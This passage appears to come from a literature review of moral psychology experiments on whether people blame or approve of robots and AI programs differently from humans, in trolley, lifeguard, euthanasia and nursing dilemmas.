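Some evidence counts against the idea that people blame robots more mainly because they can't imagine a robot having feelings about its decision. Komatsu and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed that robots can feel things such as fear and pain. On a scale from 1 to 10, the Japanese average was 3.5 and the American 2.2. If the idea were right, the Japanese participants should have shown a smaller gap in blame for inaction than the Americans, but they didn't. The test is weak, though, because even the Japanese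 ratings were low.

*Why people judge humans differently from machines* offers broadly similar evidence. People judged machines more as they judge humans when they credited the machines with more agency, meaning the capacity to plan and act, but not when they credited them with more capacity to feel. The result covers moral judgments across a range of scenarios, not blame for inaction specifically. Still, it suggests that a robot may need to seem able to weigh reasons, more than to suffer over them, before people judge it as they would a person.

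One of the team's own experiments also fits the explanation poorly. For the early draft of their chapter, Scheutz and Malle rewrote the mine story so that the train slows down because it hits the lone miner. It is presumably harder to bring oneself to use a man's body as a brake, so people should have been especially forgiving of a repairman who refused. But among the first agents participants judged, the human and the robot received similar blame, with no difference found between them. Averaged over the two agents, blame was 41.6 for directing the train at the miner and 21.5 for not doing so. However, the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed an effect of the size found in the larger series.

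A more direct test would vary how easily participants can imagine each agent's position. Researchers could ask some participants to describe what the repairman felt at the switch, or let the robot explain why it held back. Komatsu and colleagues recommend studying such explanations. If the account is right, a good reason for inaction should remove most of the robot's extra blame, but reduce blame less for a human whom people already understand.

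The account also implies that the gap should disappear when the human has no special excuse. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) compared agents that violated a norm with agents that followed one, in stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, violating the norm increased blame by a similar amount for humans and machines. The account predicts this result if nothing in the stories gave the human an excuse that the machine lacked. The extra blame for machines would then be limited to an unusual kind of case, in which a person fails to do what most people think he should and they can easily see why.

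## The case that people judge humans and machines alike

People may judge humans and machines alike most of the time, if they blame a machine more only when the human in its place has an unusually good excuse. Meier and colleagues conclude that people do judge them alike, at least when they see the machine as acting on its own. Several other experiments found little or no difference in what people permit or expect humans and machines to do. On this view, people respond mainly to what an agent does and little to whether it is human.

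Most of the support comes from null results, comparisons that found no statistically significant difference between how people judged humans and machines. A null result may mean that there is no difference, or that the study was too small to detect one. The strength of the case therefore depends on how large a difference each study could have missed.

### The mine with and without engineers

The clearest null result comes from Chen and Xie's 2025 experiment with the mine story. They recruited 1,002 participants through the online research platform Prolific, using quotas to roughly match the U.S. population by sex, age and ethnicity. Each person read one of four versions, illustrated with a man or a robot standing by the track switch. Participants answered two yes-or-no questions: whether it was permissible to divert the train, and whether the agent should do it. The story stopped before the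 agent decided, and nobody rated blame.

One version was about the repairman and another about the original study's "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot." A third used the same robot but added that the company's engineers had programmed it. The last kept the programmed robot but asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should |
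|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Answers about the repairman and the ordinary robot did not differ significantly on either question (p = .988 for "permissible" and .143 for "should"). Knowing about AI, using it or having training in it did not significantly change how participants responded to the different versions, so there is no sign that the null result hides a disagreement between experts and novices.

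Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to accept the sacrifice. Compared with the ordinary robot, permissibility was 9 points lower for the programmed robot (p = .029) and 8 points lower for the engineers (p = .053). The share who said "should" fell further, by 10 points for the programmed robot (p = .008) and 13 for the engineers (p = .001). Chen and Xie made five such comparisons for each question, and only the two "should" results would remain significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons.

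The extra sentence changed participants' answers more than replacing the man with a machine did, although it told them little they couldn't have worked out, since somebody programs every robot. A team that had tested only the programmed robot would have reported that people are less permissive toward robots than toward humans (p = .027), the opposite of what the 2015 results suggested. The equality in the table therefore holds for a robot that seems to act on its own, and Meier and colleagues attach the same condition to their conclusion.

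Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the shift. People may object to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to giving a machine such a decision at all. The written comments give some support to the second explanation. Among those who read about the programmed robot, 12.4% wrote that robots lack the moral agency to decide, compared with 7.6% of those who read about the ordinary robot. Chen and Xie treat their analysis of these comments as exploratory. They also argue that the results make it harder to say whose norms an AI should follow.

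### How large a difference could remain

Two samples can match by chance, so the identical 71.1% figures don't prove that people apply the same norm to humans and machines. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in permissibility extends about 8 percentage points on either side of zero, so the data exclude the 13-point gap that Malle and colleagues reported in 2015 but not a 5-point gap.

The answers about what the agent should do leave more room for a difference. The observed gap was 5.6 points toward the robot, with an interval from about −2 to 13. Most of that range fits the original claim that people expect the sacrifice more strongly from a robot. The permissibility answers can't substitute for these, because 89 of the 1,002 participants said that the agent should divert the train but that doing so was impermissible. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic choice people may feel that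 the duty to save lives overrides the ban on killing without canceling it.

The 2015 estimate was much less precise, with an interval from about −1 to 27 points. That interval overlaps heavily with the new one, and the two estimates don't differ significantly (p is about .11). The studies therefore don't contradict each other, although one team reported different norms for humans and machines and the other found no difference. If both studies measured the same underlying gap, the combined estimate is about 3 points, with an interval from roughly −4 to 10.

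Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two groups are alike. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out differences at least that large in both directions. Chen and Xie report no such test. Their permissibility answers would pass a standard one if the smallest difference that mattered were 7 points, but not if it were 5. If people really draw no distinction, Chen and Xie would have needed about 1,400 people per version to have an 80% chance of passing at 5 points.

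Whether a 5-point gap matters depends on the purpose. For a company deciding what its robot should do, the gap is too small to change the finding that most people accept the sacrifice from either agent. But a psychologist who thinks people hold robots to a slightly different norm could still be right.

Equal totals can also come from different reasoning. The objection that switching the train is killing came up about twice as often for the repairman as for the ordinary robot. For the robot, 7.6% objected to a machine making the decision at all, which nobody said of the repairman. Both objections count against diverting the train, so objections to a machine deciding may have made up for the robot receiving fewer objections about killing.

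Komatsu and colleagues would have excluded participants who rejected the robot as a moral agent, but Chen and Xie kept everyone. If all of the 7.6% who rejected it called the sacrifice impermissible, excluding them would raise the share who called it permissible for the robot to about 77%, 6 points above the repairman's figure. The two figures would no longer match exactly, but the difference still wouldn't be significant.

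The mine story may also be poorly suited to revealing a difference. Kneer and Viehoff, whom Chen and Xie cite, study cases in which people want an AI to act differently from a human in the same position. They observe that such differences are unlikely to appear in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people already favor saving the larger number. In the mine story, nearly three quarters wanted the repairman to divert the train, which left limited room for a larger share to want the same of the robot. A null result here is therefore weak evidence about dilemmas where people are more divided over what the human should do.

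### Other stories, other wrongs

Komatsu had earlier reported that neither the kind of agent nor its decision affected judgments of wrongness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, found the same with 195 undergraduates. The students read that a railway worker or "an artificial intelligence program" either diverted a trolley from five people toward one or left it alone, then rated the agent's behavior on sliders from 0 to 100. Ratings of permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly between the worker and the program, whichever choice the agent made.

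However, fewer than a hundred people judged each agent, so the experiment could not rule out a difference of about a third of a standard deviation in either rating. Participants also rated the program's behavior as less moral overall (53 against 62). It is unclear what they meant by "moral" if they thought the behavior no less permissible and no more wrong. They may have been expressing a general dislike of machines in that role.

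Two experiments covered a much wider range of conduct. In the first, 402 American adults watched videos of either a humanoid robot or a young woman, both called Ray. A narrator presented Ray with dilemmas about care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty, plus one with no moral content. Ray said what to do in each case and why, upholding the value at stake every time for some participants and violating it every time for others. Participants rated how good the behavior was and how responsible Ray was for it on seven-point scales.

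For all six values, people rated upholding the value as better than violating it, and their ratings barely depended on which Ray they had watched. The few significant effects of the agent, for liberty and care, were negligible in size. This broadens the support for the idea that people judge the conduct and not the agent, since few of these situations resemble the runaway-train dilemma. But because the analysis tested several values, it required p to be no higher than .008 for each, which reduces false positives but makes real differences easier to miss. It also did not include an equivalence test.

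In the second experiment, 92 local volunteers met one of the two Rays in person, with a hidden operator controlling the robot. They again rated upholding each value as better than violating it, except on loyalty, where neither the behavior nor the agent made a significant difference. On fairness, the behavior mattered, but how much depended on the agent.

| Mean goodness, from 1 to 7 | Human | Robot |
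|---|---|---|
| Upheld fairness | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Violated fairness | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Upholding fairness instead of violating it raised the robot's rating by 4.2 points and the woman's by only 0.6. If that difference is real, it is hard to say that people judged the two alike. But only 34 people met the woman, and participants were not randomly assigned. The robot was too large to keep moving, so people in earlier sessions met the robot and people in later ones met the woman. Differences between the two groups of volunteers could therefore have produced the result.

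In one study by Armbruster, Mandl and colleagues (2024), 491 people judged humans and machines in four life-or-death dilemmas. In another, 490 people judged them in four dilemmas where no life was at stake but the harm was still substantial. The best predictor of both blame and trust was whether participants agreed with the agent's choice and thought it morally appropriate, regardless of whether the agent was human.

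That is close to what the view predicts, but a factor that matters less than another can still matter. On average, Armbruster and colleagues' participants both blamed and trusted humans more than machines. There was reportedly no overall difference in how appropriate people found the two agents' actions, but an average can hide groups that lean in opposite directions. In the life-or-death scenarios, women were less likely to endorse a harmful act for the greater good when a human did it, and more likely to approve when a machine did.

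Meier and colleagues ran three studies with 628 participants in total. Unlike in the other experiments, a human and a machine acted independently in the same situation and both contributed to the harm. In the third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, and it made no difference which was the machine. People seem to have treated the machine as a second culprit rather than a piece of equipment, which supports the view more strongly than equal averages alone would.

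Putting the two agents in one story may also have encouraged equal treatment. Scheutz and Malle found that people who had just judged a robot went on to judge a human more similarly, and a participant who sees both at once has even more reason to be consistent. The agents in the stories also plainly broke a norm. Someone who thinks robots have a special duty to sacrifice one person to save four could still think humans and robots should follow the same rules on the road.

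### Blame for doing nothing

Researchers who think that only blame differs can accept most of these results. They already hold that people apply much the same norms to humans and machines, so Chen and Xie's finding supports their position as much as it supports the view that people judge both alike. Their remaining claim concerns only how much blame an agent gets for standing by in a dilemma while several people die, the case in which Malle and Scheutz reported that people blame robots most.

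Most of the null results don't test whether blame depends on an excuse that only the human has. Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, and the two Rays only said what to do in each dilemma. Meier and colleagues measured blame for breaking a norm, but the human may have had no excuse that the machine lacked.

Two teams measured blame for inaction in dilemmas, and neither found that people blame humans and machines equally. In the trolley experiment by Zhang and colleagues, average blame was 44 out of 100 for the AI program and 32 for the railway worker (p = .001). Armbruster and colleagues found more blame for humans. Averaging such studies could bring the gap close to zero even if none of them found equal blame.

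The trolley experiment does not fully support either side. The AI program got more blame whether or not it diverted the trolley, so the extra blame was not limited to inaction. The agent-by-decision interaction was not close to significant, but only about 49 people read each version. If the interaction is as large as the average in the later mining studies, an experiment of this size had roughly an even chance of detecting it.

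Findings on blame outside dilemmas are also mixed. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes a study in which almost 5,000 people judged accidents in cars that a human and a machine drive together. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. This is the kind of equal treatment that Meier and colleagues describe. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

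People do not always treat humans and machines alike when it is clear who was at fault. In the first experiment of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six stories in which a driver's mistake clearly causes a crash, and they blamed machine drivers more than human ones (p = .014).

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tests the idea of equal treatment more directly, using chains of events in which a human and an AI both contribute to a harm. When the human set the goal and the AI chose the means, participants saw the AI as more responsible for causing the harm. When the human chose both, they saw the human as more responsible. In both cases, they held the agent with more control more responsible. But when the researchers swapped the roles, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause.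 If only the role had mattered, the swap should have reversed the earlier judgments.

The evidence for equal judgment is therefore much better for norms than for blame. To establish that people also blame humans and machines equally for inaction, researchers would need to show that any gap is too small to matter. If answers vary as widely as they did in the trolley experiment and there is no real gap, researchers would need about 480 people judging each agent to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gap of 5 points out of 100. Zhang and colleagues had about a tenth as many.

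## Action, inaction and the structure of the dilemma

*I Need Your Advice…* notes that the robot in the later mining studies received more blame than the human mostly when it failed to act. People may therefore apply a special standard only to machines that fail to act.

In the mine story, an agent that leaves the switch alone does nothing, but it also refuses to kill and lets the larger number die. Participants may be reacting to any of these, so we can't tell from this story which one matters. To separate them, researchers have changed how the victim dies and written dilemmas in which the agent can't choose to do nothing.

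### Harm by action and by omission

People judge a human more harshly for causing harm than for letting the same harm happen. Psychologists call this omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron published a classic demonstration in 1991, and *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated it in a preregistered experiment with 313 Americans.

In one story, an amateur tennis player named John is about to play a famous professional for a $20,000 prize. At dinner the night before, John knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper, which is in the club's house dressing. In some versions he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while his opponent orders it. The opponent gets a stomach ache either way. In a second story, a woman who saw a car accident wants to protect the man who caused it, so she either lies to the police or keeps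 quiet.

Participants judged John's recommendation more immoral than his silence (d = 0.45), and the witness's lie more immoral than her silence (d = 0.47). They also awarded the victims more compensation when the harm came from an action (d = 0.53 and 0.40). Critics suspected that the effect in the 1991 study arose because each participant compared the versions side by side. Jamison and colleagues showed each participant only one version of each story, and the effect remained.

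*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 results from 13 articles and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. It found some signs of publication bias, but the effect remained after most corrections for it.

Some evidence suggests that people also focus on who acted when one of the agents is a machine. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, a human and an AI swapped roles in stories about hacking. In one pair of stories, participants put more blame on whichever agent carried out the hacking.

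The agent-by-decision interaction can be read as a difference between two omission biases, one for robots and one for humans. In Komatsu and colleagues' second experiment, people judged both agents more leniently for doing nothing than for acting, but the difference for the robot was about 70% as large as for the human (19 points against 27). On this reading, people forgive a robot's inaction a little less than a human's, but they don't demand that robots act.

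Jamison and colleagues' results suggest one reason why. Their participants thought that people who acted intended the harm more than people who kept quiet (d = 0.28 and 0.58). A person who does nothing may not have made up their mind, but a robot runs its program whether or not it moves a switch, so its inaction may look more like a decision. Researchers could test this conjecture by asking participants how intentional each agent's inaction was.

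The comparison with the tennis story is also loose. John's opponent gets the same stomach ache whether John speaks or not, but in the mine, four people die if the agent does nothing and one dies if it acts.

### What trolley stories tie together

In nearly all trolley-style stories, acting saves the larger number and doing nothing respects the rule against killing. A participant who wants the agent to leave the switch alone may therefore care about the rule, or may just prefer that people not intervene. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* and *Third- and concerned-party positions in moral dilemmas* both discuss this problem.

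*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) suggests that people who see a robot standing idle in an emergency may wonder why anyone gave it the job. They could then blame the robot for inaction without having any view about whether it should sacrifice one person for four.

Psychologists have developed the CNI model to separate such motives. It estimates how much weight people give to consequences (C), norms (N) and inaction itself (I). Researchers write several versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting breaks or follows a moral norm and whether it does more good than harm, and derive the estimates from the pattern of answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the model, or a newer alternative, to compare judgments of humans and AI.

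A simpler test would be to reverse the switch. Suppose the train is already heading for the lone miner, and switching it would save him but kill the other four, so doing nothing saves the most lives. If people mainly want robots to save the larger number, they should blame a robot that does nothing no more than a human who does nothing. They should still blame the robot more if they mainly want robots to act. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* uses dilemmas in which doing nothing leads to the better overall outcome, but Malle's team, Chen and Xie, and Zhang and colleagues all kept the usual arrangement, in which switching saves more lives, when they compared humans and machines.

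### Pushing a man off a footbridge

In the footbridge dilemma, the agent can stop a trolley from killing five people only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. One person dies to save five, as in the switch dilemma, but people find the sacrifice much harder to accept. The man's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and the agent kills him by physical force.

Zhang and colleagues use the dual-process theory of moral judgment to explain the contrast. According to this theory, the thought of pushing someone triggers an automatic emotional reaction that usually outweighs deliberate counting of lives. The thought of flipping a switch triggers a weaker reaction, so deliberation has more influence.

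Chu and Liu (2023), in *Machines and humans in sacrificial moral dilemmas*, asked what humans and robots should do in the switch and footbridge dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, participants held both agents to similar norms and favored the sacrifice. In the footbridge dilemma, more participants thought a robot should act than thought a human should. In a second study, people judged decisions that the agents had already made. The more strongly people thought an agent should make a decision, the more moral they judged that decision to be.

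Chu and Liu found a difference in the norms themselves, which is a problem for the view that people hold humans and machines to the same norms and only assign blame differently. The finding also supports Kneer and Viehoff's point that the standard dilemma hides such differences. Fewer people want a human to push someone than to flip a switch, so the pushing case leaves more room for a gap between humans and machines.

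It is less clear that the gap arises because the victim is used as a means. In Hristova and Grinberg's small experiment, using the worker as a means made no significant difference to how people compared the agents, but every agent only had to press a button. If both results are right, the gap may come from the physical push. People may be more reluctant to ask a man than a robot to push someone off a bridge by hand.

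### Three experiments with an AI program

Zhang and colleagues compared the two dilemmas in three experiments. In the first, undergraduates read the trolley story and blamed an AI program more than a railway worker. In the second, another 194 undergraduates read the footbridge story. In the third, 236 read both stories, and each participant saw the same agent either act in both or hold back in both. The table shows average ratings for the trolley story on a scale from 0 to 100.

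| | Human | AI program |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: blame for diverting | 31 | 46 |
| First experiment: blame for not diverting | 32 | 42 |
| Third experiment: blame for diverting | 48 | 44 |
| Third experiment: blame for not diverting | 34 | 44 |
| Third experiment: permissibility of diverting | 54 | 51 |
| Third experiment: permissibility of not diverting | 63 | 49 |

In 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed the robot 20 points less than the human for diverting the train. Zhang and colleagues' first experiment contradicts this result, as participants blamed the AI 15 points more than the worker. Averaged over the two choices, the difference in blame was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.47).

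In the third experiment, ratings of morality and wrongness did not differ significantly between the agents. In the trolley story, however, participants rated the AI's conduct as less permissible than the human's (50 against 59, p = .010). This also differs from the 2015 result, where people were, if anything, more permissive toward the robot. In the footbridge story, the averages of 47 and 49 did not differ significantly.

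The trolley averages combine acting and not acting, and the separate figures look more like the mining results. Participants rated the AI 14 points lower than the human for leaving the switch alone, but only 3 points lower for diverting the trolley. They also blamed the human 14 points less for doing nothing than for acting, but blamed the AI equally for both. None of the interactions that would confirm this pattern was statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

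Zhang and colleagues conclude that people pay more attention to who decides in the switch dilemma, and to what the agent does in the footbridge dilemma. Their second experiment fits this well, because participants rated pushing the man 26 points less permissible than holding back and blamed it 15 points more, while average blame was almost identical for the human and the AI. The third experiment, which allows a direct comparison of the two dilemmas, supports the conclusion less firmly. The difference between the human and the AI did not vary significantly between the dilemmas for either permissibility (p = .088) or blame (p = .061).

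The first and third experiments used the same trolley story, but the human got less blame for doing nothing only in the third. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the footbridge story, which half of the participants read first, draws attention to whether the agent acts, and that people then carry this concern over to the switch story. If so, the reduction in blame for the human's inaction depends partly on what participants have just read.

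These experiments neither confirm nor refute Chu and Liu's footbridge result. In the second, participants found it less permissible for the AI to push the man than for the human to (34 against 41). In the third, they found it slightly more permissible (41 against 38). The second experiment had about 49 people per version, which gives a margin of error of roughly 11 points on the difference. Participants may also have struggled to picture the scene, since it isn't obvious how an "artificial intelligence program" would push someone off a bridge.

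### A lifeguard with no option of doing nothing

Sundvall and colleagues removed inaction from the dilemma. In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two motorboaters, but not all three.

Both options are rescues, so a general preference for inaction can't favor either, and the lifeguard doesn't have to kill anyone. Participants have to weigh the number of lives against who caused the accident. Sundvall and colleagues ran seven experiments with 3,752 participants in total and an open web survey that about 19,000 people answered.

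In the first experiment, 216 participants rated their moral approval of the lifeguard's decision from 1 to 7. They approved of the robot about one point more when it rescued the fisherman than when it rescued the motorboaters (d = 0.60). For the human, the difference was 0.3 points and not significant (d = 0.17).

Participants seem to have excused the human whichever choice he made, but judged the robot more harshly for saving the larger number. If people simply wanted machines to be utilitarian, a robot should gain more approval than a human does for rescuing the two motorboaters instead of the one other person. The mine story can't reveal this pattern, because in it the robot can act only by making the choice that saves the most lives.

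The web survey asked only about the robot. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, people gave it 6.3 for saving the fisherman and 2.9 for saving the drunk motorboaters. When a motor failure had caused the crash and nobody was to blame, they gave it 4.9 for saving the fisherman and 5.1 for saving the two motorboaters. Saving an extra life thus improved the robot's rating by less than 0.2 points. However, everyone saw the drunk version first, and some may have carried their sympathy for the fisherman over to the second version.

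The evidence that people rate robots lower specifically for saving the guilty pair is weaker. Two follow-up experiments, which varied the robot's looks and intelligence, produced similar results, but the key interaction had a p-value of about .04 in the original experiment and in both follow-ups. A strong effect tested in adequate samples would usually produce some much smaller p-values.

The researchers then ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 912 participants, each of whom rated both possible rescues. This time either the fisherman or the motorboaters were drunk. People found it no less acceptable for the robot than for the human to save two drunk motorboaters instead of a sober fisherman. A replication with 811 participants found a small difference (d = 0.14).

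Participants in the larger experiment did judge the robot more harshly when it saved one drunk fisherman and left two sober people to drown (d = 0.25). That choice is worse both because it saves fewer people and because it saves the one who was drunk.

In the 912-person lifeguard experiment, people rated rescuing the party at fault 2.3 points less acceptable than rescuing the innocent one, averaged over human and robot lifeguards. They cared a great deal about fault whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* describes the lifeguard results as showing that a human may rescue whichever party he likes, while a robot may not, but this is true only of the early experiments, at most.

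### Numbers still count

A defender of the utilitarian claim could reply that the lifeguard saves only one extra life, compared with three in the mine, or that people may want robots to save as many as possible only when the people at risk equally deserve it. Sundvall and colleagues' last experiment gives the second reply some support. Its 915 participants read that both parties were drunk or that both were sober, so only the numbers differed. They found it about half a point less acceptable for the robot than for the human to save one person instead of two (d = 0.26), but equally acceptable for both agents to save the two.

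People therefore seem somewhat stricter with a robot that saves the smaller number, provided that fault does not favour that choice. This robot has acted and rescued somebody, so the asymmetry isn't limited to machines that do nothing. Failing to save someone does not by itself explain the stricter judgment, because participants did not hold it against a robot lifeguard that rescued the pair and left the other person.

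Sundvall and colleagues conclude more broadly that people judge a robot's bad decisions more harshly than a human's, but judge good decisions about equally. When they pooled their experiments, the robot got 0.29 standard deviations less approval than the human for rescuing the party at fault. For rescuing the innocent party, the difference was 0.06 standard deviations and not significant.

This rule would explain the result in the mine dilemma. Most people think the agent should switch the train, so they see leaving it alone as the worse choice and blame a robot more than a human for it. The rule also fits the idea that people find excuses for a human who chooses badly.

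The idea that machines get extra blame for the choice people think is worse doesn't fit the other dilemmas as well. In the drone story, at least 80% of participants wanted the strike to go ahead, yet they blamed the pilot more than the machines for canceling it. In Zhang and colleagues' footbridge study, participants thought pushing the man was clearly worse than holding back, but they did not blame the AI significantly more than the human for pushing him. In the first trolley experiment, participants saw little difference between diverting the trolley and leaving it alone, yet they blamed the AI more than the human for both choices.

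People can also be harsher on a machine for acting. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people accept a human nurse obeying an order to medicate a patient by force, but not a robot nurse doing the same. They accept either nurse refusing the order. Some medical decisions, such as withdrawing life support, are hard to classify as action or inaction.

People therefore do not object only to machines that fail to act. Inaction matters in the mine story, but in other stories people are harsher on a machine for acting, or for rescuing the wrong person. The number of lives also matters, but not enough to say that people generally want machines to be utilitarian. In the table, effect sizes are in standard deviations, and "machine" means a robot or an AI program.

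| Dilemma and choice | Judgment | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine: does not switch the train | Blame | Machine blamed more | 0.36 |
| Trolley: average of both choices | Blame | Machine blamed more | 0.47 |
| Trolley: average of both choices | Permissibility | Machine's conduct less permissible | 0.34 |
| Footbridge: before any decision | Should the agent act? | More people say yes for a machine | – |
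| Footbridge: average of both choices | Blame | No clear difference | 0.01 |
| Lifeguard: saves two at fault, not one innocent | Acceptability | None in one experiment, less acceptable for machine in another | 0.02 and 0.14 |
| Lifeguard: saves one at fault, not two innocent | Acceptability | Less acceptable for machine | 0.25 |
| Lifeguard: saves one, not two, with fault equal | Acceptability | Less acceptable for machine | 0.26 |

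## Medicine, driving, discrimination and other domains

The lifeguard experiments suggest that people are harsher on a robot than on a human mainly when it makes the worse of two choices. Results from studies set in hospitals, cars and farms don't consistently fit this pattern, and whether people are harsher on the machine or the human varies by setting. For example, people approve less when a robot doctor turns off a ventilator than when a human doctor does, but they blame a farm robot less than a farm worker for polluting the groundwater.

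The questions also differ by setting. Participants in the medical studies said whether they approved of a decision, while those in most of the other studies judged wrongness or blame. Some of the apparent difference between medicine and farming may therefore come from the difference between approval and blame as measures.

### Turning off a ventilator

The fullest evidence on medicine comes from *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants. In the basic story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor reviews his records, concludes that he will probably never wake up, and either turns off the ventilator keeping him alive or leaves it on.

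Participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, including whether the doctor did what was right and whether the decision was morally wrong. The researchers averaged the ratings into one moral approval score. This score is closest to a wrongness judgment, but it also covers whether the doctor did what was best for the patient, and it does not measure blame.

Among 628 English-speaking participants, approval for turning off the ventilator was 0.76 points higher when the doctor was a human than when it was a robot. Among 301 Czech speakers, the difference was 0.52 points. Neither group judged the human and the robot significantly differently when the doctor left the ventilator on.

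On average, both groups preferred turning the ventilator off. The robot therefore lost approval for the more popular decision, whereas the robot lifeguard lost it for the less popular one.

Hospitals may well use an AI to advise doctors before they let it decide alone, so the researchers also tested teams in which one member advised and the other decided. An all-human team got more approval for turning off the ventilator than teams that included a machine, by 0.57 points in a Finnish sample of 285 and 0.77 points in an English-speaking sample of 401. One of the teams with a machine had an AI adviser and a human doctor who made the decision, so keeping a human in charge does not seem to restore approval fully.

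In a larger experiment, 1,154 participants rated both possible endings. Approval for turning off the ventilator fell as machines took over more of the work, while approval for leaving it on stayed level. However, participants preferred a human decision-maker overall, and the strength of that preference differed only barely significantly between the two decisions (p = .049). The preference may have shrunk but not disappeared when Andy stayed on the ventilator.

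Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people consider how serious a mistake would be. If Andy might still wake up, turning off the ventilator would be a mistake nobody could undo, while a doctor who leaves it on can reconsider later. Someone who doubts a machine's prognosis therefore has good reason to want the machine to leave the ventilator on.

### When the patient asks to die

In another experiment, the patient is conscious, elderly and terminally ill. He feels as if he is suffocating and repeatedly tells the doctor that he no longer wants to suffer. The doctor either withholds the respirator, removes it, gives him pain relief that also kills him, or sedates him so deeply that he dies.

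In the detailed results from Laakasuo and colleagues, the 830 participants approved of the human doctor more than the robot overall, by 0.43 points. The gap was significant for three of the four treatments, including fatal sedation, but not for removing the respirator, where it was 0.29 points (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.70). The abstract is therefore too broad when it says that the difference disappeared for active euthanasia, such as giving a lethal injection or removing a respirator at the patient's request.

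That interval includes the 0.52-point gap from the Czech experiment, so a patient's request may make no difference. The researchers calculated these figures after dropping one of the six statements, which had given different results from the other five. With all six included, the gap did not vary significantly between the treatments.

Even a clear result would be hard to attribute to the request alone. Andy is in a coma and may not be suffering, whereas this patient is awake, in distress and certain to die soon. Any of these differences could affect how people judge a machine.

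### Competence and explanations

If people prefer a human doctor only because they expect a robot to be worse, that preference should disappear once they know that both are equally good. Laakasuo and colleagues gave 1,089 participants a version of the coma story in which the doctor either does precise work that colleagues praise or makes constant mistakes. Each participant read about either a human or a robot doctor and rated both possible decisions.

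When the doctors were competent, participants approved of the human and the robot about equally for turning off the ventilator (the remaining gap of 0.15 points was not significant). But they now approved of the human 0.47 points more than the robot for leaving it on, a decision that had produced no clear gap in the earlier experiments.

Participants still approved of the human more overall (p < .001), although they read the same description of each doctor's record. Expected competence may therefore explain some of the preference for human doctors but evidently not all of it. Doubts about the prognosis can't easily explain the new gap either, since leaving the ventilator on is the cautious choice.

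A further experiment tested whether people object to decisions that a machine can't explain. All 1,097 participants read about a competent AI that turned off the ventilator. In some versions, the AI used an easily explained method, such as a decision tree, and described how it led to the decision. In others, the AI used a method such as a deep neural network and said that it was hard to explain. The AI's past accuracy also varied, from 77% to 97%.

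The descriptions raised participants' ratings of how explainable the AI was from 48 to 79, but raised approval by only 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. The researchers estimate that a 12-point gain in accuracy would make up for a method that nobody can explain. Explainability and accuracy each accounted for less than 1% of the variation in approval. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment can't show that a lack of explanations is why people prefer human doctors, because it didn't include a human doctor.

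Laakasuo and colleagues preregistered all eight experiments but ask readers to treat them as exploratory, because "none of our hypotheses held true consistently." For example, they had not expected participants to prefer turning off the ventilator. The basic finding, that people approve less of a machine turning off a coma patient's ventilator, is fairly secure because it appeared in five separate samples. The researchers identified the exceptions after seeing the data, so those still need a proper test.

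### A nurse who forces medication

The same group's earlier paper, *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023), used a story in which a patient refuses to take a medicine. The doctor has told the nurse, who is a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has information suggesting that the medicine isn't strictly necessary, and either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor.

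Participants rated the nurse's conduct on ten items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. They rated the human and the robot about equally when the nurse respected the refusal. When the nurse used force, they rated the robot lower than the human in every version of the story. The table shows these differences in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Version of the story | Participants in the experiment | Robot rated lower by |
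|---|---|---|
| Basic story | 135 | 0.97 |
| Nurse is competent | 981 | 0.58 |
| Nurse is incompetent | 981 | 0.68 |
| Patient is unchanged the next day | 267 | 0.56 |
| Patient dies the next day of a sudden illness | 267 | 0.70 |

In the nursing story, people still judged the robot more harshly when it had a good record, although a good record had closed the gap for turning off Andy's ventilator. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that the patients' wishes explain the difference. The patient in the nursing story has refused, while nobody knows what Andy would want. On this view, people particularly object to machines that override a person's will.

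Another possible explanation is that people partly excuse a human nurse who forces the medicine because a doctor ordered her to, as they seem to excuse the pilot who follows orders in the drone story. If so, an order from an AI doctor should be a weaker excuse than one from a human doctor. But in an experiment with 500 participants, the gap between the nurses did not depend significantly on which kind of doctor gave the order.

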